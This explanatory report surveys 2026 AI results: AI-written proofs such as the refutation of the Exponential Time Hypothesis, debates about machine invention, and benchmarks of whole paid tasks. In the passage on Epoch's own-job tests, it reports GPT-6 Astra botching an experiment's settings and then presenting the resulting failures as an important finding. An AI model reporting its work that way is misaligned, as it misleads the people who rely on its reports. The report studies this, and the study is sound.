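The 2026 results do not refute LeCun's claim as he stated it, because the leading models no longer learn from text alone. Schema also supplies some of what he said was missing, since it stores a model of the world and searches it for plans. But a language model wrote that world model for a game it had never seen, and corrected it when a prediction failed. The results therefore challenge a broader reading of LeCun's argument, that systems built on language models could not learn how a new environment works or plan within it.

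They mostly don't address his point about the physical world. Every ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 4,096 cells that changes only when the player moves, and a few hundred lines of code can often describe its rules exactly. A kitchen or a building site keeps changing while the worker thinks, and nobody can write a program that predicts those changes in full detail. ARC Prize plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and that test will focus on invention instead.

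## 2026: New results in mathematics and science, and the question of invention

A player who works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game infers concepts that the game's designer already had. Invention is harder to recognise. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity that can serve as a scale. *Combining* brings familiar ideas together in a new way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. *Exploring* finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a chess opening that no one has played. *Transforming* changes the rules, so that people can think things that made no sense before. For two thousand years, geometers assumed that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on that line. In the nineteenth century, a few of them dropped this assumption and found other geometries that were just as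 consistent.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The difference matters for AI systems because they are trained on so much published work. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually found the solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Overlooked papers can't explain the solutions to the most famous problems solved in 2026, because many experts had worked on those problems for decades and would have noticed an answer.

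### The wave of proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 papers by an unreleased model, each about an open problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and his colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. According to OpenAI's announcement, summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from one AI agent given one prompt.

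A count of papers can include many minor results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Most of the AI results are general proofs, which have to cover infinitely many cases at once. Others are counterexamples, single exceptions that refute a claim about all numbers or all shapes, which a computer can sometimes find by trying a great many cases without much insight. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of AI results, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October papers.

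The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on 20 November, working with the company's internal Claude models. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that finding the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

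### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a good case to examine because several people have since explained the ideas in it. The problem called 3-SAT can be described using a row of *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of those named is in its given position. For example, a rule might require switch 4 on, switch 7 off or switch 9 on. The problem is to decide whether any setting obeys every rule. Engineers can translate many problems in scheduling and chip design into this form.

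Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 100 switches have about 10³⁰. Cleverer methods than trying every setting had cut the time for n switches to about 1.31ⁿ steps, but each extra switch still multiplied the time by about 1.31. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Under their hypothesis, there is some number c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Researchers might lower 1.31 to 1.2 or 1.1, but they could not get arbitrarily close to 1. Hundreds if not thousands of results about the difficulty of other problems assumed this hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026).

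OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that takes at most about

2 to the power of C × n × (log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually gets below any floor. It shrinks very slowly, though. If C were 1, the exponent would be about 0.36*n* for 10¹⁰⁰ switches and still 0.07*n* for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both algorithms also solve the harder problem of counting all the settings that work.

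### Turning a dial

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main algorithm in OpenAI's paper without advanced mathematics. Suppose a puzzle has 100 on/off switches and rules about which settings are allowed. If the switches form two groups of 50 and no rule involves switches from both groups, a computer can count the allowed settings for each group separately and multiply the two counts. It then has to try 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 560 trillion times fewer. Hard puzzles don't split like this, because their rules link switches throughout the puzzle.

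OpenAI's model found a way around this without untangling the original puzzle. Its method builds a family of related puzzles, one for each value of a number T, with the original at T = 0. At certain other values, the puzzle nearly splits into small parts, so the computer can do the counting there and use the results to work out the count for the original.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with a three-switch puzzle. The first rule requires switch 1 or 2 to be on, and the second requires switch 2 or 3 to be on. Both rules involve switch 2, so the puzzle doesn't split. Each rule gets a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight settings and adding the results gives 5, the number of settings that obey both rules.

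Now change what the second rule reads. In place of switch 2, it reads a blend, (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. When switch 3 is on, the second rule scores 1 anyway, and three settings obey the first rule, which gives 3. When switch 3 is off, the second rule scores 1 − T if switch 2 is on and 0 if it is off. Two settings have switch 2 on, so they add 2(1 − T). The total is

3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T

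At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 together have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is a linear function of T with a slope of −2, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

In a large puzzle the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs the curve's height and rates of change at several dial positions. The puzzle also never splits completely, so each team has to pass a few summaries to the others, such as how many of its switches are on. Smaller teams require more summaries, and using fewer dial positions requires more rates of change. Dias and Lima describe the core of the proof as a construction that keeps all three quantities low at once.

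This algorithm is impractical. Even if the constant C were 3, it would be faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The constants Dias and Lima extracted from the proof are far worse than 3. Anthropic's algorithm works differently but is no more practical.

### What people contributed

*A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to make the result presentable.

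OpenAI's model needed more help with that part. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and publish the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the result refuted. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo said the first version was completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release. Within days, two other researchers posted simpler proofs. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that these proofs gave up the best possible bound for simplicity.

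A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, though they found ChatGPT "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches". They already knew that the hypothesis was false, which makes looking for a proof much easier.

Brunner and colleagues pointed to an older, more cautious conjecture from 1990 as an alternative to the hypothesis. It rules out only much larger improvements, such as a running time of 2 to the power of *n*⁰·⁹⁹, and the new algorithms don't come close to that. Many of the old results therefore still hold in a slightly weaker form if researchers assume this conjecture instead.

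Other papers from the same weeks had a similar division of labour. In *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (2026), a cryptography paper, the researchers first proved a weaker version of their result by themselves. They worked out that one stronger lemma would be enough to prove the full version, and ChatGPT Astra proved that lemma at their request. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, used Claude models to search the literature, develop the proofs and draft the text, but kept control of the research questions and the final decisions.

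Such statements show who chose the questions, but not who could have chosen them. They also show that researchers can separate proving from the rest of their work, at least when someone can state exactly what needs proving. A mathematician who spends half the week on proofs now has a very different job from one who spends the whole week deciding what is worth proving.

### Whether the proofs only recombine known ideas

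There is good evidence that the 2026 proofs use ideas people already had. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric object with a quite different one from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two largely unrelated problems.

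Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT lists 92 earlier works, and some of its ingredients are very old. In the smallest version of the method that Majdoddin studied, one step uses an identity about sums of eight squares that dates from 1818. The version for two squares is

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

For example, (1² + 2²)(3² + 1²) = 5 × 10 = 50, which is also 1² + 7². Nobody had used the eight-square version to count solutions to logic puzzles in subexponential time.

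Majdoddin tested whether the method merely restated two known ones. The algorithm reduces 3-SAT to a problem about tables of numbers, in which every pair of tables shares a label with N possible values. The computer must multiply the matching entries for every combination of label values and add up the products. With four tables there are six labels, so trying every combination takes N⁶ steps. Each of the two older families of methods needs at least N⁴ steps. Majdoddin showed that the new method needs about N³·⁹³ with the fastest known way of multiplying tables. With three tables or fewer, it has no advantage over the older methods.

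The saving is small, but it shows that the method belongs to neither older family, because neither can go below N⁴. On Boden's scale, the model was exploring as well as combining, because it combined known ingredients to get a result that the known methods could not.

If using known ideas ruled out invention, human proofs would not count as inventive either. Sauer recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again, yet he calls OpenAI's two solutions "deeply creative". When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, he relied on theories that other people had developed over decades. He closed the final gap by combining an approach he had earlier set aside with the one that had failed. In one sense Wiles only recombined known ideas, though few people would describe his work that way.

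Most good mathematics combines ideas already in the literature, so doing the same does not set AI apart. When a model solves a problem that had no known solution, it is not assembling stored solutions. Experts have also praised the quality of the proofs. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved an Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a closely related conjecture, said that the solution came from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs.

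It is harder to answer the narrower criticism that none of these results obviously changed what mathematicians could talk about in the way that Georg Cantor's creation of set theory did. Bessis (2026), a mathematician, explains in *The fall of the theorem economy* why a list of solved problems might not reveal such a change. He opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," and writes that his own second-best theorem is shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, and that the preliminaries are even easier. On this view, the achievement lies in finding definitions that make the theorem easy, and such definitions rarely appear on a list of open problems.

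Bessis wrote in April, before the largest wave of results, but his argument doesn't depend on how many theorems AI can prove. It also sets a standard that most professional mathematicians never meet. New frameworks can also take a long time to recognise. Évariste Galois died in 1832, his main work did not appear in print until 1846, and mathematicians needed decades more to build modern algebra on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that people who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers could use them for all sorts of new things. If he is right, some of the papers may later look more like transformations than they do now.

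### Why it helps to have a checker

The successes are concentrated in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof. Lean, the most widely used program for this, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the ones before. *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger States* (2026) describes how the AI system AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean. The system gets a file containing definitions and a theorem without a proof. It writes a proof, and Lean reports any errors. The system then edits the proof or adds a smaller theorem to help, and repeats this until Lean accepts the proof.

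In April 2026 this produced a result in quantum physics. A particular class of optical experiments can entangle N photons so that they all give the same result when measured, one of D possibilities. Physicists wanted to know how large D can be. Earlier proofs had limited D only in special cases. AlphaProof Nexus proved that D is always less than N for four or more photons. By September, Rishi Rajasekaran, working with Codex and Claude, had proved that D can't exceed two for six or more photons.

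Checking each step of a proof can greatly reduce the number of tries a model needs. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right one time in ten. If nobody checks anything until the end, a complete attempt succeeds on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. If a program checks every step as the model writes it, and the model retries each step until it is right, the whole proof takes about 1,000 tries at single steps. Real proofs are harder, because a step can be valid and lead nowhere. Lean can't identify which direction is promising, so the model still needs judgement, but it can get steps wrong very often and still finish the proof.

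A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a model's ideas is good, and that a reviewer approves 90 per cent of good ideas and 10 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the reviewer approves about 100 bad ones and probably the good one, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the approved ideas is good. Generating more ideas doesn't improve that proportion. A program that never approves a bad proof doesn't have this problem, however many proofs the model writes.

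Only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 results and repaired another 14. Even with Lean, someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the program checks only that the proof fits that statement.

### Ideas without a checker

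No software can check whether a research question is worth pursuing in the way Lean checks a proof, and the evidence on AI's ability to choose questions is much less favourable. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford asked specialists in language technology and a language model to write research ideas on the same topics. Other specialists, who didn't know which ideas came from the model, rated its ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

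Two further findings made this less impressive. Of the 4,000 ideas the researchers had the model produce, only about 200 were distinct. In 2025, they also had 43 specialists each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers read the resulting papers, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. An idea can sound original but ignore a practical difficulty that someone with experience would have seen. The models in these studies are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

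*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) is far larger, with 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Its title gives the conclusion. Diverging means leaving the path a field is following, and negating means denying something the field accepts. Both are close to what Boden meant by transforming.

The October proofs do less to contradict that conclusion than they first appear to. Two companies' models disproved something that hundreds of papers had assumed, but Impagliazzo and Paturi had stated that assumption precisely and named it, so anyone could ask a model to prove or refute it. Einstein had to notice an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to state, that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. The 2026 proofs are therefore strong evidence that models can overturn a belief when someone points to it, but much weaker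 evidence that they can find the belief that needs overturning.

Reviewers can underrate a really new idea because such ideas often look wrong at first. They may prefer ideas that differ from the usual ones just enough to seem fresh. As a result, they could rate a model as more imaginative than it is, or overlook the occasional idea that is ahead of its time.

Experts also disagree about which questions deserve an answer, and Lean can't resolve that disagreement. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, argues that applied mathematicians build elaborate theories to solve a practical problem, then get drawn into puzzles about the theory and forget the problem. He thinks the best example is complexity theory, the field that includes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An algorithm that beats trying every setting only for puzzles too large to write down supports his view. Aaronson answers similar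 complaints by saying that mathematical ideas often become useful in ways nobody planned.

Research on AI itself falls in between. An experiment produces a score, such as a model's error rate, but it may take days and a lot of computing, and the researcher can't tell from the score what to study next. Epoch AI's *InnovationEval* (2026) addresses whether AI can automate this research yet. Models already lead part of the research at AI companies, under supervision. Anthropic estimates that they lead about a quarter of its own.

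### Designing a test for invention

AI systems can now learn the rules of unfamiliar games, but the ARC Prize Foundation thinks they still have an "invention gap," which it is trying to measure with ARC-AGI-4. Such a test is hard to design because its makers can't write down a new idea in advance and compare a solver's answer with it, as they can with the answer to a puzzle. They could set a goal and score the results, for example by how much faster a new algorithm runs. But they would then be choosing the question and giving the solver a checkable goal, and the proofs of 2026 already had both kinds of help.

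In Demis Hassabis's Einstein test, a model trained only on material from before relativity would have to rediscover the theory. The test avoids the first difficulty by using an invention that has already been made, so the examiners know what to look for even though the model can't have read about it.

Keeping Einstein's ideas out of the training data would take great care, because a scanned book from 1890 may have a modern preface. The examiners could also give too much away by asking the model to reconcile the laws of electricity with the principle that motion is relative, since they would already have chosen the problem that Einstein chose. And they would have to decide what counts as success. Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity by 1904, but he kept the idea of a single true time. To match Einstein, a model would have to give up that idea as well as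 produce the equations.

A pass would be impressive evidence of transforming creativity, but a failure would be hard to interpret, partly because nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would also have failed. The model might also be weaker than today's leading models, because there is far less text from before 1905 than companies use to train those.

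## 2025 to 2026: Tests on whole pieces of paid work

Most paid work consists of producing something a colleague or client can use, such as a price quotation, a floor plan or a working program, and few jobs require anyone to match Einstein. From 2025, several organisations tested AI systems on whole pieces of such work. In February 2026, the best score was 74 per cent on one of these tests and 4 per cent on another, as Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

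### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before models start to fail at it. It pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, according to emptysqua.re's review of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A few very slow people affect this mean less than they would an ordinary average. METR then gives models the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which its curve falls to 50 per cent.

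A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes them several times faster. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's horizons as about 12 hours at 50 per cent and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.59, which gives the rest of the curve:

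| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The two horizons are so far apart because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by only about a third, so length must double more than three times before the odds fall from four to one in the model's favour (80% success) to even (50%).

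If the model made fatal errors at a steady rate per hour, its 80 per cent horizon would be nearly four hours. The actual horizon is much shorter, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this pattern for GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't tell from a horizon which group a particular task belongs to.

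METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the 50 per cent horizon doubling about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that pace, the horizon would become 3.3 times as long in a year. Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon about 14 times as long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but even 5.3 hours is well above the old trend.

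METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR and the research group Epoch AI have also built a harder test called MirrorCode, in which models work for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best model had scored 56 per cent by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

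METR's tasks mostly involve applying known methods, but some also require inference. For example, a model debugging a complex system has to work out the cause of a problem from the result of each attempted fix.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which typically take a person about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer has to use a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quotation that follows World Health Organization standards.

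An expert in the field then sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, as Epoch AI explains. At launch, experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI estimated that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than people. But this estimate counts only the cost of running the model, not of checking or revising the work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*.

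By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties). The testing company Artificial Analysis has more recent scores, which rank models against one another on the public GDPval tasks. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. On the usual scale for such rankings, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of direct comparisons, so the two are practically level. These rankings don't measure how far either model is ahead of professionals.

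A score of 74 per cent also means that the expert preferred the professional's work on about one task in four. The score doesn't show how serious the faults were, because clumsy formatting and a wrong price both count as one loss.

GDPval mainly tests whether a model can apply concepts. The model is told what to produce and has to use professional knowledge that it learned in training or can look up.

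### The Remote Labor Index

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built their Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Many of the projects are visual. One, for example, is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, using only photographs.

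Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Work that looks good can still fail, because nobody will pay for a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions, as one of the test's researchers told HCAMag in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

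When the index came out in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 of the 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the models accounts for part of this rise. The first systems had an hour per project and few of the right programs installed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision.

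Even Fable 5's better attempts had obvious faults. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a differently shaped stone, it produced a far better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

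Using Fable 5 could also cost more than hiring a person. The model had a budget of $150 for each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, while the original clients paid about $600 on average. Someone would also have to check the work to find the one project in six that was acceptable. The cost would be lower if the model often stopped early or if an employer gave it only the kinds of project it does well.

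The projects mostly require following a client's instructions, but some also require inferring the client's taste from a few reference pictures. Original design work can involve invention too, though the evaluators judge only whether a client would accept the result.

### Epoch's own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho, a researcher there, describes trying earlier, that February, to automate three tasks from his job that required planning, creativity or taste. The models failed at all three.

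The larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports, has 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

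*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Yet every piece of work would have needed revision or been unusable. The models did best at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, and worst where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples.

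In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the length limit for their answers so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who checked only that the report had a clear finding and supporting data might have missed the mistake.

Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but it made a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The task tested whether the model could infer a concept, because it had to work out from the examples what Epoch leaves out of a chart. Designing useful experiments is closer to invention, and the models could suggest promising directions more easily than they could turn them into runnable experiments.

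Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do makes the average score a poor measure of progress, because the score can stay the same while AI does more of the work. In a follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of the six she tested met the standard for an employee.

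### Why the scores disagree

The tests differ in what they provide, what they count as success and who decides:

| Test | Information provided | What counts | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A complete, precise task | Passing the task's checks | Mostly a computer | About 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) |
| GDPval | Only what is relevant | Matching or beating a professional | Experts, without knowing which is which | 74% (February 2026) |
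| Remote Labor Index | Only what is relevant | An acceptable complete project | Evaluators acting as clients | 15.8% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | About what a new employee gets | Share of requirements met | Epoch, by its own standards | 65% |

Partial credit makes a large difference to scores because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of requirements, as it does with the number of steps in a task. A model that meets each of 20 requirements 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, scores 91 per cent on average with partial credit but meets all 20 on only about 15 per cent of projects. Epoch's 65 per cent is therefore consistent with the much lower score on the Remote Labor Index, and it doesn't mean that employers could hand over 65 per cent of the work.

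Workers often have to find the relevant information themselves, and GDPval mostly doesn't test this. Another test, APEX-Agents, gives models a file system cluttered with duplicates and documents from unrelated projects. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30 per cent. But the tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, so the clutter may explain only part of the difference in scores between the two tests.

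The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably reflects the kind of work each one tests. GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and slides, which models handle better than the video and 3D design in the Remote Labor Index. Untidy files can't explain the gap, since both tests supply only the files each task needs.

The index's projects also take people longer, about 29 hours on average. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by length, models did no worse on the longer ones. They failed at some tasks that professionals do quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, and took minutes to finish some programming and digital art work that would take a person hours. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable summary of ability in programming but a poor one for remote work in general.

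Replacing human judges with AI can also inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but, like the models it was judging, had trouble using the software needed to inspect the files. Automatic checks can miss faults in code too. METR found that models scored substantially lower when it assessed their work as a whole instead of running a fixed set of checks.

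### Experienced developers with AI

These tests compare a model working alone with a person working alone, but most people use AI as a tool. METR measured the effect of using it that way in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

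Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20 per cent. People's estimates of how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence, even when the people are experts who have just finished the work.

The developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average and knew many things that nobody had written down, such as why an odd piece of code was there. The AI had to infer these from the code, and the developers spent time checking and correcting its suggestions. The trial used tools from early 2025 and doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

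METR began a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers now refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. This bias makes the newer figures hard to interpret, but the refusals are a sign that developers had come to value the tools.

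### Claude's share of work at Anthropic

AI companies have also published figures for their own use of AI. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions, according to an October report by Infobae on the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to write, then review the result.

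Both figures measure the volume of code, which is a poor measure of work. If they count code in the same way, the code Claude did not write could be up to four and a half times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be doing more than four times as much coding themselves while also directing Claude. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity much more than it raised software releases.

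In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. They may have rated Claude's role too generously, as the automated judge did with freelance projects, though a constant bias would not explain such a large rise in six months.

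Leading a piece of research does not always require inventing anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents looking for a new training method on Epoch AI's InnovationEval achieved at most 15 per cent of the improvement from a method devised by people. Much of a research company's work is running experiments, preparing data and fixing software, which mostly require applying and inferring concepts.

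### Learning on the job

New employees may also produce work that needs revision, but employers expect them to improve. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models cannot replace employees because the models don't improve in this way. He had spent about 100 hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, for example by rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work at about five out of ten and found no good way to make them learn from his feedback.

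Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. Normally, a student tries to play, hears the result and adjusts. If the teacher instead sent each student away after one mistake and wrote instructions for the next, who had never played, no instructions would be good enough. Patel accepted that a model can pick up someone's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

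Patel was describing a limit on what this report calls inferring concepts. An editor learns from months of corrections what makes a good clip, and could not write most of it down. Companies can train a model further on such corrections, but that takes many more examples and much more preparation than telling a colleague once.

When a long session fills the space available for text, the usual remedy is to replace older material with a summary, which may leave out why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a version of its coding tool, Codex, in which the model keeps notes across such sessions and can search the original text for anything the notes omit. Astra also makes better use of very long texts than GPT-5.6 Sol. When tested on finding the right one of eight similar items in a text of between about 500,000 and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 per cent and Sol scored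 73.8 per cent.

Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, such as a client's dislike of orange, but it is less clear that they can store a skill. An AI that can find an old correction may also fail to recognise that it applies to a new case.

To test whether models improve with practice, Epoch AI has them play Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. Each model plays the same opening section repeatedly, taking notes, and only its last games count. It has the rulebook but must work out good strategies itself, which requires inferring concepts from experience. An expert can achieve about 20 of the 21 objectives.

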